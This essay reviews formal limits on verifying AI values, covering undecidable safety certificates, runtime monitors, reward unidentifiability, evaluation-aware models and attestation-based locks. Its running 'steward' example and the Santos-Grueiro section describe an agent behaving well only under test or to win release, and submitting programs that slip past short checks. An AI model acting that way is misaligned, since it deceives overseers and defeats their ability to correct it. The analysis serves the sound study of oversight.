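The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is about certificates, which are finite, machine-checkable evidence that a program satisfies a rule. For example, you can certify that a program performs the forbidden action by giving the number of steps it takes to do so, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and check. A checkable rulebook has a fixed procedure for checking certificates, and it covers the programs that have a valid certificate. Certificates can be of any finite length, and the search for one may never end.

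Pérez-Acle considers three rules and asks, for each, whether one rulebook could cover exactly the violations and another exactly the compliant programs.

| Rule | One rulebook can cover all violations | One rulebook can cover all compliant programs |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
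| Any of these, judged on a fixed number of steps and inputs | Yes | Yes |

The answers for the forbidden action follow directly from the halting problem. For secrecy, Pérez-Acle builds two programs from the same machine *M*. The first publishes its secret if *M* halts, so it complies exactly when *M* never halts. The second publishes 0 immediately if its secret is 0, but only after *M* halts if its secret is 1. Its outputs for the two secrets therefore differ, and leak the secret, exactly when *M* never halts. A rulebook that covered all the compliant programs, or all the leaking ones, would therefore confirm every case in which a machine never halts.

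Similar constructions work for the duty to answer requests. One program answers request *n* unless *M* halts within *n* steps, in which case the program hangs. It meets its duty exactly when *M* never halts. Another program waits for *M* to halt before it answers any request, so it fails its duty exactly when *M* never halts. A positive duty is therefore harder to certify than a prohibition.

In general, a certificate can establish only what a finite record of visible behaviour settles. Such a record can show that a program opened the safe, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle proves that a rulebook can cover exactly the programs on one side of a rule about visible behaviour if and only if a machine can list finite records such that a program belongs on that side when its behaviour includes one of them. The side that includes a program that never does anything visible can't have a complete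 rulebook, because a program with an empty record may always be about to act. He advises rule writers to require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before the program acts.

Even a short, readable program with no hidden code can be hard to certify as safe. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved the conjecture, and certifying the program as safe would amount to proving it.

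### The safe program that a rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct, for any sound rulebook (one that never certifies an unsafe program), a safe program that the rulebook fails to cover. The program contains a copy of the rulebook's checking procedure and can read its own code, using a standard method for writing self-referential programs. It searches all possible certificates for one that certifies its own safety, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one.

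A sound rulebook cannot contain such a certificate. If it did, the program would eventually find it and perform the forbidden action, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe because it never does anything forbidden. If the checking procedure takes *n* bits, the program takes only *n* bits plus a constant.

We have just proved the program safe, assuming the rulebook is sound, so we could add it by hand. But the enlarged rulebook would omit another safe program. The omission does limited damage, because rejecting a safe program lets nothing harmful through.

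### Time limits

Real systems usually limit how long a program may run, which makes every question above decidable. To find out whether a program performs the forbidden action within *T* steps, a checker can run it in isolation for *T* steps.

A mechanical check can't always predict quickly whether a program will take a forbidden action within a time limit. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the checker on its own code, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it before the limit is therefore wrong. To be always right, a checker must spend about as long on such programs as the time limit itself, to within a constant factor on standard models of a computer. He built such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated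 the program for the full time got any of them right, and it got all of them right.

The same reasoning is still relevant to real computers, even though their finite memory makes it decidable whether a program will ever do something forbidden. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* configurations, so if it hasn't done anything forbidden after that many steps, it has begun to repeat itself and will never do so. But a checker that is always right may need about 2^*m* steps to find out. For 100 bits, that is about 10^30 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

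### Choosing what to admit

Fortunately, a checker doesn't have to classify every program. Let *P* be the programs it may admit and *O* the smaller set that it is obliged to admit. It does its job if the set *A* that it actually admits lies between them:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

By Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, a checker that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when there is a decidable set *A* between *O* and *P*. If the checker may leave some programs waiting indefinitely, it is enough that one rulebook covers exactly the programs in *A*. The theorem is easy to prove, but it explains why useful checkers exist in spite of Rice's theorem. The checker that guards the core of the Linux operating system admits only the extension programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. Under another scheme, proof-carrying code, the program's author has to supply the proof.

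The steward's list of charities works like such a set *A*. The early steward needed a list that included the kitchens it most wanted to fund and excluded obvious misuses, not a test that sorted every possible payee into good and bad. Whether "on the list" is the right rule to check is a separate question. The device will also refuse many good payees. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe cases such a list admits, using tiny machines for which exact answers are available. The simplest safe list, which admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

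### Random programs and hostile ones

Worst-case theorems don't tell us how often the worst case occurs. Pérez-Acle therefore generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested them by running each for a limited number of steps. Only 1.6% of them were unsafe. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions and 30.2% of those with 24. With 32 steps the figure for the longest programs fell to 0.2%, with 64 steps the test missed two programs in total, and with 128 or more it missed none. (He excluded programs that his methods couldn't classify.)

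However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that kept their secret. Almost all of these published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so the two outputs differed whenever the test stopped. Running the Goldbach program for a million steps produced no violation, though the same test caught a program built on a false conjecture at step 1,001.

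Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle to checking comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Random strings of instructions rarely delay their forbidden actions, but programs written to defeat a checker can always do so. He doesn't claim that the figures apply to deployed AI agents, and they probably don't, since such agents don't write programs by picking instructions at random.

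If a steward whose values have drifted writes the programs it submits, it has a reason to write the rare bad programs that a short test misses. A sound checker still stops them, because it rejects any program it can't certify. So undecidability alone doesn't give the steward a way past the lock, but it does force the early steward to choose between a checker that accepts some bad programs and one that rejects some good ones.

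### Two claims that go too far

Two other preprints from 2026 draw stronger conclusions. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ, which turns a program *x* into a new program Φ(*x*). For a broad class of such rules, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every *x* whether *x* and Φ(*x*) are either both safe or both unsafe. This result correctly applies Rice's theorem to a new property. He also claims that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe after its next change, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

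Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not imply that no algorithm can predict whether a safe program will stay safe after it is modified. That would be very bad news for anyone who wants to lock the values of an agent that changes, but Gumbau Mezquita's own example refutes it. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the modification Φ restricts each program so that it can answer only the input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. No algorithm can decide whether a program was safe in the first place. A system can also keep changing and still have a lasting certificate. For example, an agent might rewrite its planning code every day but send every payment through a small component that it cannot alter, and a checker could certify that arrangement once.

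*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) measures the information in a string, called its complexity, by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The paper shows that for any sound formal verifier, there is a threshold *n* such that the verifier can't prove of any particular case both that it complies with a policy and that its complexity exceeds *n*. If it could, a program shorter than *n* could search through the proofs and print the first such case, contradicting the proof that the case's complexity exceeds *n*.

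Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all complex cases of compliance, but the proof never uses the compliance condition. It is essentially Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem, that a formal system can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit, with that condition added. A payment order with a very long random reference number is highly complex, but the bank's program can still confirm that the amount is at most 10,000 by comparing two numbers.

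### Why a monitor can't enforce a value

Schneider and later researchers write about computer security, but the reason a monitor can't enforce secrecy seems to apply to values too. Suppose that two kitchens, North and South, are on the steward's list, and that either may be serving more meals when a payment is due. A steward guided by concern for the hungry will pay whichever kitchen is serving more, so the trace it leaves at the bank could be either a payment to North or a payment to South. A steward loyal to North's director will pay North whatever happens, so the only trace it can leave is a payment to North.

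The caring steward could have produced every trace that the loyal steward can produce. A policy that evaluates traces one at a time must therefore pass the loyal steward if it passes the caring one. But concern for the hungry guides only the caring steward. So "the steward's concern for the hungry guides its payments" is not a property of single traces, and by Schneider's result no monitor that works on these traces can enforce it.

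If the bank's program also received the meal counts, it could check that each payment goes to the kitchen serving more meals. This is a safety property, and checking it would help the hungry by stopping the loyal steward the first time South was ahead. But a steward that wanted only to keep its position could also pass the check. So could the loyal steward in a year when North was always ahead, and it would leave the same trace as the caring steward, including the meal counts. The loyal and caring stewards would have acted differently if South had been ahead, but the trace doesn't show that.

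A monitor can ensure secrecy by enforcing a stricter rule than necessary, in the extreme case by forbidding all messages. This works because secrecy is the absence of a connection between the secret and the output, so forbidding enough outputs will produce it. A stricter rule can't ensure that a value guides a program in the same way. A program that does nothing satisfies every rule that Schneider's monitors can enforce, except a rule that nothing can satisfy, yet no value guides it. For concern to guide the payments, there has to be a connection between need and payment, and forbidding actions can't create one. A monitor that inserts actions could create one by paying the neediest kitchen itself, but the payment would then be guided by the early steward's concern, as with its old list of charities, and not the present steward's.

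This answers the behaviourist objection for monitors. If caring about the hungry is just a disposition to feed them whatever the circumstances, then it is a fact about all the runs the steward might have produced, and the monitor receives only one. A long and varied trace narrows the gap because it shows what the steward did in many situations. It is weaker evidence about situations that haven't come up, or about a steward whose values have recently changed.

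If the steward is a program, a checker that reads its code can work out what it would do even in runs that never take place. For a simple steward that pays whichever kitchen reports the most meals, a page might be enough to prove that the payments depend only on the meal counts. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but the early steward could agree to trust only successors about which the checker can prove such things. The early steward would still have to specify which pattern of behaviour, across all possible runs, amounts to concern for the hungry.

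Rice's theorem is also compatible with mentalism, because it covers only what programs compute and not their internal states. Some facts about a program's inner workings are easy to read from its code, while others, such as whether it ever reaches a certain line, are as hard to determine as whether it halts. Computability theory doesn't establish which of these facts, if any, would show that a program cares about the hungry.

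## Why the same behaviour fits many sets of values

Suppose a checker gave the early steward a complete and correct table of what its successor would pay in every situation. The early steward would still have to infer its successor's values from the table, and very different values can produce the same table.

Statisticians call this a problem of identification. A hidden quantity is identifiable from some kind of data if any other quantity would have produced different data. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't identify either of them, and learning the sum a second time doesn't help. Let P_v be the probability distribution over observations that an agent with values v would produce. Then v is identifiable if P_v′ differs from P_v for every other candidate v′.

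Most of the formal results come from reinforcement learning, which models an agent as moving between states of the world by taking actions. A reward function gives each move a number, and the agent tries to maximise the total, discounting each later step by a factor γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that achieves the highest expected total. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from the behaviour and try to recover the reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) sort all reward functions into groups whose members would produce the same data. With unlimited data, a learner can identify the right group but not which reward function in it is correct.

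### Different rewards, same choices

Suppose a steward is at home with a payment to deliver. It can go straight to the kitchen, which ends the task, or call at its ally's club first, and once at the club it can stay or go on to the kitchen. Two stewards get the following rewards:

| Move | Steward A | Steward B |
|---|---|---|
| Home to kitchen | 10 | 10 |
| Home to club | 0 | 90 |
| One more step at the club | 0 | −10 |
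| Club to kitchen | 10 | −90 |

Steward B seems to love arriving at the club and hate leaving it. Let γ be 0.9. For Steward A, going straight to the kitchen is worth 10 and going via the club is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. For Steward B, the direct route is also worth 10, and the detour is worth 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9. Going to the club and staying for ever is worth 0 to both. Both stewards therefore make the same choice everywhere and never visit the club.

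Steward B's rewards come from Steward A's by a general recipe. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number (here 100 for the club and 0 for the home and the kitchen). Then set

R_B(s, a, s′) = R_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The first move of a journey adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total, and the second adds γ times γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later state. All that remains is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every journey from s₀ and so can't affect which one is best.

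Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based term to the reward never changes which policies are optimal. Such a term is the discounted value of some function at the next state minus its value at the current state. They also proved a partial converse: no other change, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies unless we know more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a 1975 version of the first result, and note that the converse needs an assumption about how actions lead from state to state.

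It is doubtful whether Stewards A and B differ in their values, since they rank whole courses of events in the same way and would agree about every gamble between them. Their reward functions differ roughly as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. This difference has consequences only if something else about the stewards changes. If both became less patient, with γ at 0.5, Steward A would still go straight to the kitchen, which is worth 10 to it against 5 for the detour. Steward B would go to the club and stay there for ever. The discounted penalties for staying would total only 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20, so this plan would be worth 90 − 0.5 × 20 = 80, against 45 for the detour and 10 for the direct route.

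Observers can narrow the range of values that fit an agent's behaviour by seeing how it acts under different conditions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward functions that fit an observed optimal policy as the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. Each further environment adds more inequalities, so fewer reward functions satisfy them all. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that choose with a known kind of randomness, and whose reward depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads. Perfect knowledge of such an agent's policy is not enough to determine its rewards, but knowing its policy under two discount rates, or in two environments that work differently enough, determines them up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability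 from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that further observation cannot determine this constant.

Other differences in reward are real differences in values that don't yet affect behaviour. If Steward A had a mild liking for the club, worth 0.5 a visit, the detour would be worth 9.5 and it would still go straight to the kitchen. The problem is more troubling when the result of an action is uncertain. Suppose a kitchen turns a payment into meals half the time and wastes it otherwise. One steward values the meals at 10 and the waste at 0, and another does the reverse. Both expect a value of 5 from paying the kitchen, so if both value leaving the money in the bank at 4, both will pay. Then a new manager raises the kitchen's success rate to 90%. The payment is now worth 9 to the first steward, which keeps paying, and 1 to the second, which stops.

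Skalse and colleagues consider an agent whose environment changes how it responds to some actions. They prove that for any reward function that fits the agent's old behaviour, another fits it equally well and gives those actions any expected rewards we choose in the new environment. The result requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads, as they do for an agent that cares about the hungry. In economics, the Lucas critique describes a similar problem, that patterns in people's past choices may not predict what they will do once a policy changes. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives this as a reason to seek the actual rewards rather than just some rewards that fit the behaviour.

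Behaviour may also fail to distinguish what an agent wants from what it expects. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared two learning programs. One received extra rewards from a potential function, while the other received only the ordinary rewards but started with different estimates of how good each action would be. He proved that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable.

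### Values and ways of choosing

All these results assume that we know how the agent chooses, usually that it chooses well. So does the theory of revealed preference, in which a complete set of consistent choices fixes a single ranking. People choose badly in many ways, so what they do reflects both what they want and how they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents the way an agent chooses as a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and gives a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π, and an observer who knows only π has to find both p and R.

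Suppose the steward pays its ally's charity, which will serve 50 meals for the money, when it could have paid North, which would serve 300. At least five explanations fit:

| What the steward wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Money for its ally | Takes the best option for its purpose |
| Meals for the hungry | Believes whatever its friends tell it about their kitchens |
| Meals for the hungry | Takes the worst option for its purpose |
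| Ruin for its ally | Takes the worst option for its purpose |
| Nothing | Pays its ally's charity, whatever it wants |

The early steward installed its lock because it feared that the explanation in the top row might be true. Gullibility is a different fault, and better information might correct it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is one line, because a planner can output the policy π no matter which reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

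Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem either. For any planner p, define its opposite −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). An agent that combines the opposite planner with the opposite reward function then has the policy

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

which is the policy of the original agent. If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational and always does what is worst by its own standards. Wherever we put them, the rational agent that wants R and the anti-rational agent that wants −R do the same thing.

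When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as Hasan does, by the length of the shortest program. Adding two minus signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), so the two are about equally simple. The last explanation in the table, whose planner ignores the reward function, is even simpler. Any pair that explains a policy must contain enough information to compute it, and this pair needs little more than that, so it is close to the shortest explanation possible.

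These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, including the double negation, can be written as short programs. They also conjecture that any sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones, since it must include the strength of each bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their argument for the conjecture is qualitative, but even without the conjecture, simplicity doesn't rule out the double negation.

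One might reply that saying a steward wants its ally's ruin but always fails to bring it about is only a perverse way of saying that it wants its ally to prosper. A programmer can record meals as negative numbers and have a program minimise the total, and nobody would conclude that the program hates feeding people. An interpretivist would reject the perverse description from the start, because interpretivists hold that we have to interpret agents as largely rational.

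Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people reject such descriptions all the time, but they argue that people rely on shared assumptions about what it is reasonable to want and what counts as rational to do so. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that we can't learn them from behaviour alone. People also don't share them completely. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which answer is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles. Some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other answer.

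The early steward can build a normative assumption into its device, such as that its successor will be competent at getting what it wants. This rules out the perverse explanations, but it also rules out the explanation that the successor is gullible, so the device would classify a gullible steward as one whose values had drifted.

A device that acted on its guess would run a greater risk. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from work on corrupted reward signals to an agent with no information about the reward function it is supposed to maximise. For every policy the agent could follow, there is some reward function under which it would suffer at least half the maximum possible loss. An early steward might want its device to pay kitchens according to the inferred values of the steward's successor, but the device could not do so safely if its only information was the successor's behaviour.

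### Behaving well for the test

In practice, an observer sees only a sample of an agent's conduct, and the agent may be able to tell which of its actions are in the sample. Suppose the program at the bank drops all its limits once the steward has made 52 weekly payments of 10,000 to whichever kitchen was serving the most meals. A steward that cares about the hungry will make those payments. So will a patient steward that cares only about its ally, because it can then send the ally the remaining 480,000.

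The preprint *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats testing AI language models as an identification problem of this sort. An evaluation regime is a finite test protocol, such as a benchmark or a set of hostile prompts, that determines which interactions the tester can observe. A hypothesis about the agent specifies how it behaves in all possible interactions, perhaps by describing its goals or preferences. The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that would give the same distribution of test results as the true one. An agent is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some signal correlated with the test. The signal may be as slight as a formatting habit, and the agent needn't think about tests at all.

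Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
2. The agent's behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with the test.
3. Two different hypotheses give the same behaviour throughout the tested set and different behaviour outside it.

Therefore, no behavioural test under that regime can tell these two hypotheses apart. The theorem is true but weaker than it may seem, because the third assumption nearly contains the conclusion and the proof doesn't really need the second. Two agents that act alike in every tested interaction will give the same results whether or not they can recognise a test. Evaluation awareness matters because it gives an agent a practical way to satisfy the third assumption. It also means that a tester may learn nothing new from running many more tests of the same recognisable kind.

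Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid without touching lava. In the test layouts, the bridge always has guardrails. In deployment, only half the layouts have them, though the lava is equally deadly. One agent always takes the safe path. The other takes it only when guardrails are dense, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. Over 100,000 episodes per agent in each condition, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time in the tests and the conditional one 0.008%. In deployment, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional one 48.381%. He wrote both policies himself, so the figures show how large a difference a test can miss, not how often agents have such policies.

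He also shows that the probability of any kind of action can differ between testing and deployment by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between what the agent observes and which condition it is in, assuming that both conditions are equally likely. If I is 0.02, the bound is 20 percentage points. If the agent can't learn anything about its condition from what it observes, I is zero and its behaviour can't differ at all. Testers can therefore lower the bound by making tests harder to recognise. This would be difficult at the relief fund, because a steward that knows the program's rules also knows when the limits will end.

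For a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro used a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, that had two modes. It was supposed to output a label meaning "refuse" when its opening instructions announced an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" when they announced deployment. With the original wording of those instructions, it gave the right label every time on prompts that were new to it. A tester who used only the evaluation wording would have concluded that it always refuses.

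He then tested the model on 2,880 cases, half evaluation and half deployment, with the announcements reworded but their meaning unchanged. The model gave the right label in only 15.9% of cases and no valid label in two thirds. Of the 960 valid labels, 959 were "refuse", split almost equally between evaluation and deployment cases. So the model had learned to respond to particular sentences, not to recognise evaluations in general. Santos-Grueiro takes the drop in accuracy as further evidence that test results reveal little about the policy behind them. It also suggests that a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd about this model. The demonstration shows that a model can pass a fixed test perfectly while having another mode, but not that models develop one by themselves or could hide it from a varied test.

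In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied coding models that had learned to act differently in test-like settings. They found that a difference remained even when the models' written reasoning no longer mentioned a test. The forum report *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, which has not been peer reviewed, found that test-related cues in prompts predicted changes in how often six models refused requests. The forum post *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* argues that testers should worry less about whether a model can recognise a test, because this awareness does no harm if the model follows the same policy in every context.

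### What a few questions can settle

Checking whether an agent's values are acceptable doesn't require finding out exactly what they are. Brown, Schneider and colleagues use this in *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) to design short tests, which they compare to a driving test. They count a robot as aligned with a human if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function, and as nearly aligned if, wherever it starts, it earns at most a small amount ε less of that reward than the best policy would. A robot can therefore be aligned in this sense without holding the human's values.

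Their main theorem makes two assumptions. The robot is rational, so it takes only actions that are best by its own reward function. Its reward function is also a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. For example, suppose we know that the steward scores each payment by

w₁ × (meals served) + w₂ × (thousands paid to its ally)

and that the weights are all we are missing. A payment to North gives 300 meals and nothing to the ally, and a payment to the ally's charity gives 50 meals and 10 thousand. The steward prefers North exactly when 300w₁ > 50w₁ + 10w₂, or w₂ < 25w₁. One truthful answer about which payment it prefers settles whether it will choose correctly between these two charities, although the weights remain unknown.

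Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can verify exact alignment by asking a robot which of two behaviours it prefers, or by asking for its reward weights or its rewards in a few states. In one of their examples, a robot on a small island gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step on land and −50 for each step in water. Two questions are enough to test any rational robot whose rewards depend on the same three features: whether it would rather go to the goal than wander over more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water.

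In a driving simulation with an artificial "human", their best tests classified every reward function correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. They also prove that a tester can check near-alignment across an infinite family of environments with two queries, but each query returns the robot's entire policy in an environment the tester designed.

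The guarantee doesn't hold without the assumption of rationality. Brown and colleagues show that a tester who knows nothing about an agent can't establish exact alignment by watching finitely many of its actions. An agent that chose between the right payment and the wrong one by tossing a coin would pass 20 checks about once in a million attempts, a risk that a tester could accept for many purposes. More seriously, the early steward can't count on truthful answers. A successor loyal to its ally has every reason to say that it prefers North. The list of features may also be incomplete. If the successor had come to care about North's director being elected to the town council, a question about meals and the ally's income wouldn't reveal it.

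Assumptions about an agent's mistakes can also help. An agent that always takes its best option shows which option is best, but not by how much. Suppose instead that it chooses between two courses of action at random, with probabilities proportional to e^G, where G is the total reward of each. If it picks North over South 73% of the time, the difference in reward must be about 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible move. A noisy agent's choices can therefore reveal more about its rewards than a perfect agent's, but the inference is only as accurate as our knowledge of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices rarely fit such a formula exactly.

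### Which differences matter

How much of this ambiguity matters depends on what the early steward wants to know. Skalse and colleagues define when data are good enough for a purpose. Let f(R) be the data an agent with reward function R would produce, and g(R) be what we want to find out. The data suffice if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. By this standard, the early steward can predict where Stewards A and B will take the money without telling them apart, as long as their patience doesn't change. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment the data came from.

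The steward that values waste is different, because a better kitchen manager is enough to change its behaviour. A value lock has to last for years, and a town will probably change in unexpected ways during that time. A lock that monitors only a steward's payments can't show in advance which steward would respond well to those changes.

The early steward may also want to know how to deal with a successor that pays the wrong charity. If the successor is gullible, accurate meal counts should lead it to pay North again. If it has become loyal to its ally, the counts won't change which charity it pays. Arranging for the successor to receive the counts could therefore help the early steward tell which is the case, unless a loyal successor realises why they have arrived and pays North for a while to hide its loyalty.

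The early steward learns least from compliance under the lock about whether removing the lock would be safe, because a drifted steward has its strongest reason to comply while compliance might lead to its release. For cases like this, Santos-Grueiro suggests recording a model's internal states as well as its outputs. Two models that act alike in every test may still compute their answers differently, and a device that could read their internal states could use that difference to tell them apart. He doesn't claim that present methods of reading these states are reliable enough to provide a guarantee.

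## What hardware and cryptographic locks establish about an agent

If the steward is a program, its memory, its weights and the rules that bind it are stored bits. Cryptographers can check stored bits far more reliably than anyone can check motives, so a value lock based on their methods looks promising. Four of these methods are relevant here.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. The early steward could publish the hash of its program. This is a simple kind of commitment, because anyone can later hash the program again and compare. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key signs a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

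Measured boot applies hashing to a whole computer. *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) describes the standard design. When the machine starts, a small trusted component hashes the first software to run and writes the result to a tamper-resistant chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Each piece of software then does the same for the next, up to the operating system. In remote attestation, the chip signs this chain of hashes and sends it to whoever wants to check the machine. The chip can also "seal" data, releasing it only if the hashes match a chosen set. The early steward could seal the key to the bank account so that only its original program could use it.

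A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a company has published a commitment C to a model's weights W, made with a random number r that hides them. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows, for an input x and an output y, that

there are some W and r such that C = Commit(W, r) and y = f(W, x)

where f runs the model. The bank could then check that a payment order came from the agreed model and not from an altered one, although the weights remain secret.

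| Device | What a successful check establishes | How the check can succeed after concern for the hungry has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | These bits are the same as before | The program is unchanged, but its new records lead it to favour the ally |
| Digital signature | Something with access to this key signed this message | The drifted steward signs with its own key |
| Measured boot and attestation | This machine loaded this software when it started | The software loads correctly, then reads a year of the ally's letters |
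| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The committed model gives this output for this input | Someone committed to the weights after the steward had drifted |

The middle column includes nothing about values, and its statements would be equally true of a steward that wanted to starve the town.

### Attesting a property instead of an identity

These checks establish that a file, key, program or model is the expected one. Sadeghi and Stüble criticise ordinary attestation because someone relying on a machine usually wants to know whether it behaves well instead. A company can't analyse every version of every operating system, so it will accept a few common ones and shut out alternatives such as Linux. A security update also changes the hashes, so the chip will no longer release sealed data. A steward whose bank key was sealed to its exact program would lose access to the fund if it fixed a bug.

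Sadeghi and Stüble therefore propose that a machine should attest a property, meaning an aspect of its behaviour that meets a requirement. Their examples include keeping programs strictly separate and complying with privacy law. Ideally, the chip itself would check whether the software has the property. They think this is difficult and perhaps impossible in practice, so they have a trusted third party examine a configuration S and sign a certificate that S has property P. The machine then has to show only that it is running S and that a valid certificate links S to P. It can do so in zero knowledge, without revealing what S is.

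Their paper does not cover how the third party evaluates the property. The device checks that the machine loaded certain software and that a certain authority signed a certificate, but the authority judges whether that software has the property. *PAL*M* (2026) extends property attestation to large generative AI models and also relies on a trusted authority to supply the reference values for each property. An authority could in principle certify that the steward still cares about the hungry, but it would first have to determine this without help from the chip.

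Updates raise the same issue. Sadeghi and Stüble suggest letting the owner move sealed keys to a new configuration if a certificate shows that it has the same properties as the old one. This would let the steward fix its bugs, but somebody would have to decide which new versions have the same values as the original.

### Governable AI

The preprint *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these devices in an ambitious design for controlling AI. Its lead author, Donglin Wang, works at Nankai University and at Sursen Corp., a company in Beijing. Readers may want to keep this in mind when reading the paper's comparison table, where its own framework is listed as the only approach that fully solves any of the three threats considered.

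The AI in this design can't operate anything directly. It sends each command to a rule enforcement module, which applies a function

rectify(c, r, s)

to the command c, the rules r and the present state s of the machine. If c complies with the rules, the module passes it on. Otherwise, the module replaces it with a safe alternative, which may be to do nothing. For a self-driving car, one rule might limit the steering angle according to the car's speed, and the module would reduce any larger angle to that limit. The rule language excludes recursion and probabilities, so programmers can test the module thoroughly and prove that it applies the rules correctly.

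A secure platform protects the enforcement module. A Trusted Platform Module chip ensures that only software with a valid signature runs, and the enforcement module accepts only signed rules. The private keys stay inside special chips on USB sticks, which people use at signing terminals that are always offline. The designers can also require several people to sign each new set of rules.

Wang and colleagues assume the worst about the AI. It wants a catastrophe, has "infinite intelligence" and knows every detail of the system that constrains it. They make three assumptions in return:

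- H1: The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
- H2: The AI can attack through software and networks but can't attack the hardware physically.
- H3: People can write a reasonable set of safety rules that, if fully enforced, keeps critical systems from being compromised in ways that threaten society.

Their formal proof is short. It represents H3 as the claim that there is a set of rules q such that, for every command c and every state s,

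rectify(c, q, s) ∈ Acceptable(s)

where Acceptable(s) is the set of commands that are acceptable in state s. The signatures then establish that the module m which the machine loaded is the genuine one, so it computes rectify, and that the rules r which it loaded are the signed rules q. Therefore m(c, r, s) = rectify(c, q, s), which is acceptable by H3.

Until the last step, the proof only concerns whether the module and the rules are the right files. H3 introduces the idea of an acceptable command, and the conclusion repeats it unchanged. We could replace "acceptable" with "feeds the hungry", assume that the steward's list of charities guarantees this, and prove by the same steps that every payment feeds the hungry. The proof also assumes that the people with the keys signed q rather than a worse set of rules.

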